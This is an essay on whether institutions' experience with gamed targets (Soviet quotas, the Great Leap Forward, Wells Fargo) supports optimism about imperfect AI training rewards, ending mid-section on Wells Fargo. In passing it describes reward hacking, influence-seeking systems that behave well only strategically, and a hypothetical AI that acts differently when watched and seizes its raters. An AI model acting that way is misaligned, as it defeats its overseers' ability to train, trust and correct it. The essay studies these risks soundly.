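# When gamed metrics fail outright: institutional cases and optimism about imperfect AI rewards

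## The argument from institutions and the meaning of outright failure

Organisations often use numbers to direct people's work. A planning ministry sets its factories a quota in tonnes, a bank tells its branches how many accounts to open, a police chief answers for the number of recorded crimes, and a school district pays bonuses based on test scores. Each number is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the organisation's real goal. An indicator and the rewards and penalties attached to it form a metric regime, and people who work under one soon find that they can sometimes improve the number without doing the job.

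Many institutions still seem better off with such targets than without them, and some writers on artificial intelligence find this reassuring. Developers train AI systems on numerical rewards, which are proxies too. If governments and companies get tolerable results from poor measures and self-interested staff, perhaps developers will get them from poor rewards. Soviet plan targets, the sales goals of the American bank Wells Fargo, police crime statistics, and Atlanta's school tests are notorious cases against that hope. How much they count against it depends on what counts as failure, a word people use for anything from a padded report to a ruined economy.

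### Gaming and Goodhart's law

When he was 20, Eli Tyre decided to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and as a result he moved to lighter books that he could read faster. He tells the story in Tyre and Wentworth (2023), *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Switching to lighter books is a mild form of gaming, which means making the measured result look better without advancing the goal. The term also covers falsifying data, such as writing down forty pages after reading ten. If Tyre had also stopped taking notes because notes add no pages, that would have been effort substitution, which means neglecting unmeasured work in order to do more of what is measured. Effort substitution requires no dishonesty, and an audit of the page count would not detect it.

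Before the page count became a target, it may have been a fair sign of how much Tyre was learning. Goodhart's law is the observation that such a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens, and the differences affect how much damage to expect.

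The mildest Goodhart effect is called regressional. Picking the highest scorers on an inexact measure partly selects for luck, so the results disappoint a little. No choice of measure avoids this, but a high score still goes with a better result than a low one. In the extremal form, someone pushes the measure so far that conditions change and its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In the causal form, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them, without teaching the students anything. The adversarial form involves other people with aims of their own. The standard example is the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, that people bred cobras to collect it, and that the country ended up with more snakes than before. Goodhart effects therefore range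 from slightly disappointing results to outcomes worse than the original problem.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that the importance of all these effects depends on the optimisation pressure on the proxy, meaning how hard and how widely an agent searches for ways to raise it. They think AI will apply a great deal of this pressure.

### How a reward trains an AI model

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI models, a reward function scores the model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score is exactly right. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the example of chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1, and every other position 0. With language models, developers can reward a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests. When there is no right answer, as in judging which of two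 poems is better, they use human preferences, as RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* explains. People choose between pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward function to many of these choices, assuming that a person is more likely to choose the higher-scoring output when the gap between the scores is larger. The fitted function then provides the scores during training. It is a proxy because its scores only approximate people's choices, and those choices only approximate what people want.

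Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Van Roy describes an early example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to fetch a key. People compared short clips of play, and researchers fitted a reward function to their choices and trained a program on it. The program climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy thinks that the raters had favoured clips that led towards the key, and that the fitted function rewarded a step on the way as if it were the goal.

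### Christiano's forecast and Hanson's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped popularise this method of learning from human choices, also wrote one of the best-known warnings about it, *What failure looks like* (2019). It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but nobody can find out by trial and error whether Alice's victory would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime. Machine learning widens the gap because it searches through a huge number of strategies for whatever raises the measured quantity.

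In Christiano's forecast, the proxies track what people want at first and later stop doing so. Companies initially earn profits by serving customers, but eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces eventually raise the public's sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people keep up by improving the proxies and forbidding the worst abuses. But as the systems grow more complex, fixing these problems becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people leave it to more trial and error, again aimed at something easy to measure. A second part of the essay describes a more sudden danger. Training might favour systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only while doing so serves that aim. Many of them might then fail together in a crisis from which recovery is impossible.

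Christiano concedes that in the short term the process would look much like corporate lobbying or the usual principal-agent problems in human institutions, and that people really would grow richer for a time. In comments under the post, he wrote that his median outcome was one in which people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He disagrees with the optimists about whether the repairs that have kept institutions tolerable will keep working.

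The economist Robin Hanson thought the forecast contradicted a large body of research. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treats it as a principal-agent problem, the economists' name for the situation of someone (the principal) who pays another (the agent) for help but cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can then extract more than the job would otherwise pay, and the principal gets less of what he wants. With metrics and training rewards written in, Hanson's reply becomes what may be called the optimistic argument, the inference from institutions' tolerable results with gamed metrics to tolerable results from imperfect AI rewards:

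1. Institutions delegate work to agents who have aims of their own, and judge them on incomplete information, including metrics that the agents can game.
2. The losses are real but limited. Hanson finds it plausible that they grow roughly in step with the activity: do twice as much, get twice the value, lose twice as much to the agents.
3. Economists have not found that smarter agents are more troublesome, other things equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and typically produce modest losses all the same.
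4. An AI system trained on an imperfect reward is another such agent.
5. People should therefore expect AI systems to deliver less than a perfect agent would, and still to leave them better off. Anyone who expects a catastrophe has to say what makes AI different.

Hanson writes about delegation in general and does not discuss numerical targets. But the argument should still apply to them, because they are a common way to supervise people whose work managers cannot watch.

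The claim about smarter agents needs the most care, because a model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot show what happens as agents become smarter. Hanson instead supports the claim with a thought experiment about a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the realm. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse with abler advisers, and he suspects the child does better. Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, objected that this reasoning assumes institutions strong enough to hold the advisers to their contracts. Hanson also lists conditions that economists have found to make agency harder, such as hidden actions, noisy information about outcomes, and agents who can easily coordinate. Several of these might well describe advanced AI systems, so the agency relationship could be unusually bad even if intelligence is harmless in itself.

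Christiano did not accept Hanson's account of what he feared. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked him whether his scenario required agents to extract enormous gains, and he said it did not. He thought AI would probably make humans wealthier in absolute terms, but that they would lose their share of influence over the future. They could also lose the wealth in a conflict with AI systems that had grown rich in their service. Hanson and Christiano thus disagree partly about facts and partly about how to measure success, since someone who measures it by income could call a world a success that Christiano would call a failure.

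The comparison with human agents remains in use. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies principal-agent economics and the common law of agency to AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Kolt uses these frameworks to help address what he regards as serious risks, so one can accept the analogy without sharing Hanson's confidence.

### Grace on corporations, and the slightly wrong reward

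Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a different appeal to institutions. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) replaces AI systems with corporations in the usual argument that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Most of the argument still applies. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. Yet most people regard the harm corporations do as a problem to manage, and few expect it to end the world. Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they are not smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that the argument about AI then needs to include those differences as premises.

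Grace does argue from institutions, but about the relationship between a corporation and society, not the one between a manager and a salesman with a quota. In Grace's comparison, the corporation as a whole is the agent with slightly wrong goals, and society tolerates it. Evidence that a sales target backfired inside a bank therefore bears on the comparison only indirectly, through the harm the bank did to the rest of society.

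The same essay comes closest to the question of imperfect rewards under the heading "Small differences in utility functions may not be catastrophic", where the argument does not depend on institutions. Grace notes that people differ in their values, and probably would even after long reflection. A future run by an AI system with values somewhere within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by other people. Incentives can also make agents with a wider range of values behave acceptably, as they do with most ill-natured people, though Grace grants that this range is probably narrower for more capable creatures. It is therefore not enough to show that training is imperfect. One also has to know how far off the values will be and how far off is too far, and Grace says that nobody knows the latter. She hopes the distance will be small because image generators that learned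 from photographs do not usually produce faces without noses.

All this would strengthen the optimistic argument, but none of it comes from the record of targets and bonuses. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she sees no case for thinking it overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the original argument avoids them.

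Tyre asks a similar question in the LessWrong dialogue. If the people who rate an AI system's outputs have predictable biases, the reward will be wrong in some places and the world will lose some value there, but why would that be a disaster? John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees that errors in the reward do little harm if they are small everywhere. He worries about regions where human ratings are very far from what people want, because strong optimisation pressure will push a system towards them. In one of his examples, an AI system has learned to pursue high ratings for their own sake and, once it has the power, locks the raters into suits that press the approval button for them.

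Tyre was not fully persuaded. He replied that trainers would punish anything like that whenever it appeared in simulation, and that with enough examples they might pin down a concept of happiness on every dimension that matters, even if it stayed fuzzy. Wentworth answered that a system which understood its own training would know that real raters were watching the simulation. It would learn to leave simulated raters alone because interfering with them earns a bad rating, and for the same reason it would have an incentive to seize the real ones. They disagree about how a trained system behaves in situations unlike its training. The history of institutions comes up only once, when Wentworth remarks in an aside that the modern economy has put mild pressure on people's ratings and predictions of their own happiness, and has made most of them visibly well-off though often not that happy.

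Only Hanson's reply and Grace's passage on corporations, then, depend on how institutions have fared. An unfavourable record would not affect Grace's point about small differences or Tyre's question.

### What would count as an outright failure

Historical cases provide a test of one step in the optimistic argument, the claim that losses are limited. The test depends on a metric regime's net effect, which is the change in the real goal, after all harms, compared with what would have happened without the regime. A regime that people gamed is a partial success if its net effect was still positive. Tyre's page count may have been one, if the alternative was an evening of television. A regime is an outright failure if its net effect was zero or negative because gaming and its consequences cancelled or outweighed the gains.

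The optimist's argument predicts partial successes, so no number of them counts against it. But a few outright failures, if they are real and not rare, would undercut it, because they would show that people of ordinary ingenuity can game a target until it has no benefit, under far less optimisation pressure than machine learning can apply.

The "not rare" part of that condition is harder to establish, because Hanson's claim concerns the general run of cases and can survive some exceptions. Cases collected because they ended badly show that disaster is possible, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how often it happens. Even a low failure rate is reassuring only if the failures are survivable. A bank can dismiss its managers and abolish its quotas, but the second part of Christiano's essay describes a failure that leaves nobody in a position to correct it.

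Whether a given case was an outright failure at all breaks down into three tests, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. *Did the indicator part from an independent measure?* An independent measure tracks the same goal but is one that the people under judgement cannot easily influence. If the official figure improves and the independent one does not, or improves much less, gaming is the likely reason.
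2. *Did the goal fail to improve compared with no regime?* A comparison of before and after will not settle this, since the goal might have risen or fallen anyway. It takes a similar place or period without the regime, or some other good estimate of what would have happened.
3. *Did total harm exceed total gain?* The account has to include neglected work, bad decisions that people made on false data, and injuries to staff and the public. These rarely come in the same units, and reasonable people will weigh them differently.

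The third test determines whether a case is an outright failure, and a net effect of zero counts as one. A "yes" on the second test is usually enough to predict the result, because if the goal did not improve and the regime did any harm, the net effect is negative unless there were benefits elsewhere. After a "no", the third test is still needed.

Suppose a city starts paying its road crews a bonus for every pothole they report as filled, and suppose all the effects can be measured on a single scale. The crews' reports show that the streets have improved by 10. Surveyors who drive the streets and compare them with those of a similar city that pays no bonus find a real gain of 4. To earn the bonus, the crews have stopped clearing drains, and the resulting flooding is a loss of 3. The council has also trusted the reports and put off resurfacing roads that were breaking up, a further loss of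 3. The net effect is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, so the bonus is an outright failure even though the potholes did improve. Someone who carefully studied only the potholes would have recommended the bonus to other cities.

If the council instead distrusts the reports, sends its own engineers to inspect the roads, and resurfaces them on time, it avoids the loss from decisions based on false data. The crews still pad their figures by 6 and neglect the drains as much as before, but the net effect is now 4 − 3 = +1, a partial success.

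An auditor would find the same invented repairs in both cities, and the newspapers could print the same story. A scandal proves only the first test, by showing how far the records were from the facts. An inquiry into false reports does not need to establish whether the streets were better than they would have been without the bonus, or what the city lost through its drains and unrepaired roads.

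## Soviet and Chinese plan targets: archives, interviews and growth figures

From the end of the 1920s until 1991, the Soviet government ran most of its economy through numerical targets. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, chose the priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and provinces, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. A factory's quota was usually a rouble value of gross output at fixed plan prices, while a farm had to deliver a certain weight of grain or meat. Managers' pay and careers depended on the ratio of reported output to the plan. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of accounting fraud based on Soviet court and party records, cites an estimate that a director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary.

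Planners could not drop the targets and pay for whatever a factory made, because one factory's output was another's raw material. The economist Martin Weitzman explains in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) that too little of an intermediate good can be a disaster and too much is practically worthless. Planners therefore needed to know in advance roughly what each factory would produce, but the managers who knew best had bonuses that depended on the answer.

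### The ratchet

A manager could gain by claiming, before planners set the target, that the factory could produce very little. He could also gain by not beating the target by much, because planners based next year's target on this year's output. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year and has a target of 100. It gets a bonus of 10 for meeting the target, plus 1 for every unit above it, and no bonus if it falls short. Next year's target equals this year's output. In the second year, a shortage of materials cuts capacity to 112.

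| | Year 1 (target 100) | Year 2 (capacity 112) | Total bonus | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager produces all he can | Makes 120, earns 30 | Target 120, makes 112, earns 0 | 30 | 232 |
| Manager holds back | Makes 105, earns 15 | Target 105, makes 112, earns 17 | 32 | 217 |

The cautious manager earns 2 more, and the country gets 15 fewer units. Without the shortage, both managers would have earned 40, so under these rules even a small risk of a bad year makes caution the better choice. A manager who knew exactly how bad the second year would be could safely have produced 112 units in the first and still earned 32 in total. The cautious manager doesn't know this, so he produces less to leave himself a margin.

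Alec Nove, a British economist who studied Soviet industry largely through the Soviet press, described the managers' rule of thumb in 1958: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Bevan and Hood quote the line in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), which compares English health targets with Soviet planning. Even managers who lied seem to have followed the rule. In the 16 fraud cases where Harrison knows the level of fulfilment the manager claimed, the lowest claim was exactly 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9 per cent.

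Economists have disputed whether planners raised targets in response to good performance, a practice known as the ratchet. David Granick argued from Soviet statistics in 1980 that they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies with East German data showing that planners adjusted targets partly in response to results, and argues that Granick's Soviet sources support the same conclusion. A manager who believed in the ratchet would have had reason to hold back whether or not planners used it, but if they did not, he would have had little reason to go on believing in it.

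In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a new bonus formula to make managers more candid. Planners proposed a provisional target and bonus, and the enterprise could then pledge a higher or lower output. Each extra unit pledged raised the planned bonus by an amount β. Each unit produced above the pledge added a smaller amount, α, and each unit of shortfall subtracted a larger amount, γ. Official guidance set α at least 30 per cent below β and γ at least 30 per cent above β.

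With a provisional target of 100, a provisional bonus of 10, and values of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 for α, β and γ, a manager who knows that the factory can make 120 gets the largest bonus, 30, by pledging 120. If he pledges 100 and makes 120, he gets 10 + 14 = 24. If he pledges 130 and makes 120, he gets 10 + 30 − 13 = 27. Weitzman also shows that when the manager is unsure of output, the best pledge is one that the factory has a probability of (γ − β)/(γ − α) of meeting, which here is 0.3/0.6, or one half. Planners who wanted safer pledges could raise the penalty for shortfalls.

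The proof behind the formula assumes that the manager ignores the effect of this year's output on future targets. The government meant to fix the numbers for five years at a time, which would have weakened the ratchet without removing it. According to lecture slides by the economist Grigoriadis, the scheme failed because managers expected planners to respond to a high pledge with a higher target in the next period. The formula could have worked only if planners had promised not to use what they learned from the pledges and had kept that promise.

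### Hoarding, rushing and false reports

Joseph Berliner, an American economist, reconstructed the daily life of Soviet managers in the 1950s from interviews with émigrés. *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform* summarises his findings. Managers hoarded equipment, labour and stocks, rushed to meet the quota at the end of each plan period (a habit known as storming), and favoured products that were easy to make over ones that customers needed. They also worried constantly about getting supplies, so hoarding was partly a sensible precaution, but it kept other factories from using machines that sat idle in case of trouble.

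Soviet records document the same habits. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan in 1952 with equipment it had hidden from the planners. In Chelyabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, builders finished more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December. In the last days of the year, city leaders accepted as complete 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plaster, water supplies, drainage or heating, and in some cases roofs. Repairs to housing built there in the previous two years had already cost 27 million roubles. In 1959 the city's executive had shared a million-rouble bonus for fulfilling a plan that it had illegally reduced and then failed to complete properly.

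Many managers went further and reported goods that did not exist. Russians called such entries *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied them in summaries of 59 of the 160 trials that followed a secret 1946 decree against false reporting, and in 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that the party's own investigators considered proven. Where the records allow a calculation, the average fraud amounted to about a quarter of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases.

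The damage varied greatly between kinds of fraud. In August 1943 a Chelyabinsk tank factory reported that it had met its monthly plan, but it didn't finish the month's tanks until 15 September. It then had to misreport September too, and finished that month's quota on 15 October. The minister congratulated the factory on a third prize in a national contest, which was probably its undoing, because the workers knew the prize was undeserved and began to grumble. The army still got the tanks, about two weeks late.

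In the Ovruch district of western Ukraine, local leaders met the 1960 plan with receipts for 2,000 tons of nonexistent potatoes, which the farms had supposedly sold to the state and were storing until spring. The procurement office paid the farms 340 roubles a ton. In spring, the farms bought the imaginary potatoes back at the retail price of 700 roubles a ton. On paper, the farms had met their delivery plan and the procurement office had bought and resold 2,000 tons at the proper margin, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and workers in eastern Ukraine went without food that the plan had assigned to them.

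Such a scheme needed accomplices, since a buyer who depends on a delivery notices when it fails to arrive. Superiors often helped, because they too had plans to fulfil. They were also lenient afterwards. In four out of five cases that party investigators considered proven, the penalty was reassignment or something milder. Harrison suggests that this was not only favouritism, because when a plan was impossible and nobody wanted to admit it, a false report could be the least bad outcome for everyone, including the dictator.

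None of this evidence shows how a typical factory behaved. Berliner's wartime émigrés included army deserters, forced labourers and people who had retreated with the Germans, and those who left later were mostly junior staff who knew of important events second-hand. The Soviet press was censored, but it also ran a permanent "self-criticism" campaign encouraging readers to expose slack and dishonest managers, so its articles describe a great many bad factories. The archives are free of these distortions, but they record only detected frauds, and officials probably wrote up the more serious ones.

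The sources agree on the main point. In *The Contribution of the Soviet Archives*, Berliner looked back on his early work after the archives had opened and concluded that Western scholars had been largely right. The sources differ more on scale. Émigrés told interviewers that small deceptions were universal and large ones rare and foolish, but the frauds in Harrison's files are often enormous. Both could be true if investigators seldom pursued small frauds. Harrison suspects they missed at least a hundred minor violations for every one they recorded.

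### The giant nail

In the best-known story about Soviet targets, a nail factory made masses of tiny nails when planners set its quota by number, then a few enormous ones when they switched to weight. The most extreme version is a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* that shows a single gigantic nail hanging from cranes. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and an official answers that it doesn't matter because the factory has fulfilled the plan.

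*We are still making one big nail*, an essay by the international development research network GDN, dates the cartoon to 1957, while others trace it to a 1954 issue. The American magazine *Newsweek* printed a milder version as fact in 1957, about a factory in Kuibyshev that made only small nails and then only large ones. It is unclear whether the factory inspired the story or the reporter had repeated a joke. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, call the cartoon "famous if perhaps apocryphal". No records of a factory that made one giant nail have been found.

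In documented cases of the same problem, customers got usable products, but making them took more material than necessary. A plant in Tambov that made chemical equipment avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its quota was in tonnes. Makers of rolled metal had a similar reason to keep their products heavy. The cartoon illustrates a real incentive but exaggerates its effect, because a giant nail is worthless. The Soviet leadership knew about the problem and allowed people to joke about it. According to Russian Life (2021), *Krokodil* represented the official view, which gave its staff more freedom to ridicule.

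### Meat from Ryazan and cotton from Uzbekistan

In December 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. To do so, the country would have to raise its meat deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of the rural province of Ryazan, promised to triple his province's deliveries in a single year. Khrushchev publicly endorsed the promise, and other provinces made their own.

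At first the reports were astonishing. Harrison recounts that farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as if they had already happened. They also bought meat in other provinces and delivered it to the state again, so the same meat was delivered several times. A farm that did this lost money each time, because it paid the retail price and received the lower state price.

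By October 1960 Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. Many farms could not pay their workers, who stopped turning up. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders were disgraced, and the government made false accounting punishable by up to three years in prison. According to official figures, presumably after some correction, the country produced slightly less meat in 1960 and 1961 than in 1959.

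Ryazan is the strongest Soviet candidate for an outright failure. The reported deliveries diverged from the farms' bank balances and the meat in the shops, which Larionov could not control. National output, the actual goal, fell slightly when it should have been rising steeply. No group of provinces without a campaign is available for comparison, so the campaign might have raised output a little while some other misfortune lowered it. But the campaign also reduced the herds and ruined the farms, so any hidden gain would have had to be large to outweigh the damage.

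The Ryazan affair also bears on Robin Hanson's suggestion that losses to agents grow roughly in proportion to the activity. One province could cover its shortfall at a modest cost by buying meat from its neighbours, but once they all tried it, nobody had any meat to sell. The fraud became a national crisis because so many provinces copied it, and someone studying Ryazan in the first months would have had little warning of this.

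Harrison adds that false reports protected part of the herd. Meeting Khrushchev's target honestly would have meant slaughtering even more animals, which would have left consumers worse off in the end. Gaming normally makes a system of metrics less useful, but when the target itself is destructive, faking results may do less harm than meeting it.

The fraud in Uzbekistan, which grew most of the Soviet Union's cotton, lasted longer. Its leader, Sharaf Rashidov, promised Moscow ever larger harvests, up to 6 million tonnes a year. Investigators in the 1980s concluded that officials had invented roughly 4 to 5 million tonnes between the late 1970s and 1983, nearly a full year's harvest, and that the state had paid billions of roubles for it. Farms, ginning plants and textile mills all had to take part, because otherwise someone would have noticed the missing cotton. These totals are uncertain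 because investigators worked under political pressure to find corruption, and defendants later accused them of extracting confessions by force.

The invented cotton clearly passes the first test, but it is harder to say whether it passes the second. Uzbekistan grew several million tonnes of real cotton a year, and production had expanded greatly under the plan. The harms of cotton production, including child labour in the fields and the draining of the Aral Sea for irrigation, came mostly from this real cotton, so an accurate count would not have saved the sea.

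### Soviet growth and its rival explanations

The plan as a whole is a much harder case than the single campaign in Ryazan, because Soviet industry grew. Between 1928 and 1950, steel output rose about sixfold and electricity output about eighteenfold. Western economists who recalculated the national accounts in the 1950s found that the economy had grown at well above the American rate of 2.9 per cent a year.

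Official growth figures were much too high. Soviet statisticians reported that national income rose more than eightyfold between 1928 and the mid-1980s. Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who rebuilt the series from other evidence, put the increase at less than sevenfold. The answer to the first test is therefore clearly yes for the economy as a whole, although even Khanin's figure implies average growth of more than 3 per cent a year.

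Output that managers invented was probably a small part of this gap. Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating", under which managers exaggerate by about the same proportion every year, so the reported level of output is too high but its growth rate is correct. Harrison's records show that cheating came in waves, with peaks in 1943, 1952 and 1960. Figures for particular years could be badly wrong, but Harrison considers cheating an unlikely source of bias in long-run growth, because many frauds only shifted output from one month to another and officials were supposed to correct the rest after discovering them.

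Prices distorted the figures more. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* describes how planners measured output until 1950 in the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". Products that had not existed in 1926 had to be assigned prices, and a high price made the plan easier to fulfil. A factory could raise its gross output by replacing an old product with a slightly different one that had a higher price. This was also gaming, but the goods existed, so an inspector would find no invented output.

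The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that the plan raised output above what it would otherwise have been, partly because of output targets. He reasoned that a capitalist firm stops hiring when another worker costs more than he produces, while a Soviet factory that had to meet an output target, and could count on the state to cover its losses, went on hiring. In a country with millions of underemployed peasants, this moved people from farms, where they added little, to factories, where they added more. Allen blamed the slowdown after 1970 largely on bad investment decisions, such as spending heavily to modernise old plants and to extract resources in Siberia.

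Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013). They modelled the economy as two sectors, farming and industry, and compared the Soviet record with a continuation of tsarist trends. They estimated that Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16 per cent afterwards. For someone born in 1928, the loss and the gain roughly cancelled out, not counting the harm done by repression. The result depends heavily on what one thinks tsarist Russia would have become, and Stalin's policies look worse if the alternative is growth like Japan's.

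Both studies assess a package of policies, and plan targets were only one of them. The state also decided how much of the national income to invest and in what. Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet Union writing in the 1950s, calculated that about 85 per cent of industrial investment between 1929 and 1941 went into producer goods, such as steel and machinery. A country that invests on this scale will produce more steel under almost any system of bonuses. Cliff also expected growth to weaken as more investment went to farming, housing and arms, which would happen whether or not anyone gamed the targets.

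The waste may have had other causes. Soviet planners had no market prices to tell them which goods were scarce. The State Planning Commission also had a staff of only about 900 in the early 1930s, and Stalin changed its investment figures on a whim. After reading the archival studies, Berliner thought that much apparent inefficiency might have come from overwork. The informal deals that look like gaming may also have kept the economy running. A director who bribed a supplier to get his coal broke the rules, but sometimes he was also making up for a fault in the plan. Braguinsky, an economist who credits the Soviet Union with achieving industrialisation, argues that the planned economy owed much of its performance to a parallel system of unofficial incentives.

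The second test therefore has no firm answer for the Soviet Union. Heavy industrial output in the first decades probably rose more than it would have under a passive government, partly because of the targets. The likely answer for consumer goods and farming is much less favourable.

The third test concerns human lives. The famine of 1932–33, which is usually estimated to have killed between 5 and 8 million people, came after the state had forced peasants into collective farms and seized grain to meet its quotas. If those deaths are attributed to the system of targets, no gain in steel output could plausibly outweigh them. But Stalin could have taken the grain without setting any targets for managers, and managers' gaming was not the main cause of the starvation. Soviet planning may well have been a net disaster without being an outright failure in the sense used here, which requires that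 gaming and its consequences cancel the gains.

### The Great Leap Forward

China's Communist Party adopted Soviet planning in the 1950s, then tried to grow faster than it allowed. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which merged peasant households into huge communes and demanded enormous increases in grain and steel. Officials competed to announce record harvests, some of them physically impossible. The government first put the 1958 grain harvest at 375 million tonnes, almost twice the previous year's, and later revised it to 200 million. It also declared that steel output had doubled to 11 million tonnes, but about 3 million came from small local furnaces and were useless to industry.

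The state used these figures to decide how much grain to take, so, unlike the Soviet tank factory's false report, they directly affected who would eat. In 1957 it procured 48 million tonnes, about a quarter of the crop. In 1959 the harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, and the state procured 67 million, about 40 per cent, although it later sold some back to the countryside. It exported about 4 million tonnes that year. The 1960 harvest was about 144 million tonnes. Estimates of famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

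Famine struck some provinces far harder than others, so researchers can compare them. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kung and Shuo Chen used these differences to test whether ambition made provincial leaders more ruthless. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee had a great deal to gain from promotion to full membership, while full members had little chance of rising further because the next step was the tiny Politburo. Kung and Chen found that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher and an excess death rate about 1.1 per thousand people higher.

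This is some of the best evidence that career incentives, and not only Maoist enthusiasm, drove the seizures. But it compares only a small number of provinces, and Beijing did not assign leaders to them at random. Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao revisited the question in 2014 and put more weight on political loyalty than on the hope of promotion. The comparison also concerns how much grain leaders took, not how much they lied about the harvest.

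In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared report that the countryside as a whole kept enough food in 1959 to avoid a severe famine. They also find that death rates that year were higher in places that produced more food per person, though in normal years they were lower there. They argue that this happened because the state set procurement in advance from expected harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest fell short.

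Suppose the people of two regions each need 100 units of grain. Planners expect the fertile region to grow 200 and the poor one 120, so they demand 100 from the first and 20 from the second. Then both harvests come in a fifth below expectations. The fertile region grows 160, hands over 100, and has 60 left. The poor region grows 96, hands over 20, and has 76 left, so people starve first in the fertile region, even though it grew more grain.

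The mechanism in this example requires only an honest forecast and a rigid quota, with no false reports. Meng, Qian and Yared consider it an important contributor to the deaths. False reports would have made its effects worse by raising the forecast. They may also help explain why the quota was rigid, since a government that has learned to distrust local officials cannot easily tell whether they are reporting real hunger or trying to keep back grain. In 1959 Beijing suspected peasants of hiding their harvest, and party officials searched homes for it.

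The gap between 375 and 200 million tonnes settles the first test. The second is whether grain output would have collapsed anyway, most obviously because of bad weather. In *The Great Leap Forward: Anatomy of a Central Planning Disaster* (2005), Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang used differences between provinces and years to estimate how much each cause contributed. They attributed about a third of the fall in output to the diversion of labour and other resources from farming to industry, and more than a quarter to procurement that left peasants too hungry to work properly. They found that weather contributed less than either. Leaders who believed the reports of 1958 thought they had grain and farm workers to spare, so false data caused some of that diversion.

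On the third test, the campaign's net effect was catastrophic, and no recorded benefit comes close to offsetting the harm. How much of the catastrophe gaming caused is less certain. Some people would have died even under honest reporting, because Mao's targets were reckless and the state could take food by force. But officials had strong reasons to inflate the harvest figures, and the government used those figures to decide how much grain to take. The Great Leap Forward is therefore a stronger case of outright failure than the Soviet plan as a whole, and averaging it with milder cases would not make its harm tolerable. From 1961 the party corrected course by cutting procurement, importing grain and loosening the communes, after the deaths had made the real harvest impossible to hide.

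## Wells Fargo's sales goals: what the investigations found

From 2002 at the latest until 2016, Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers did not want or did not know about. The bank had competitors, shareholders and regulators, and its customers, unlike those of Soviet factories, could take their money elsewhere. All of this should have limited what employees could get away with.

They did so in the name of cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. Someone with a checking account may also want a savings account, a credit card or a mortgage, and a bank that already knows her finances can judge well what to offer her and at what price. From 1998 Wells Fargo relied increasingly on this strategy in its branch business, the Community Bank, which brought in more than half of the company's revenue. From at least 2000 it also published a cross-sell metric,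 the average number of its products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013.

In the *Wells Fargo Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), which resolved a Department of Justice criminal investigation, the bank admitted that managers presented the rising metric to investors as proof of success and that its growth affected some executives' pay. The metric was a proxy for customers who use many products and bring in more profit. But it counted every product until the bank closed it, including unused debit cards, which could stay open for up to four years.

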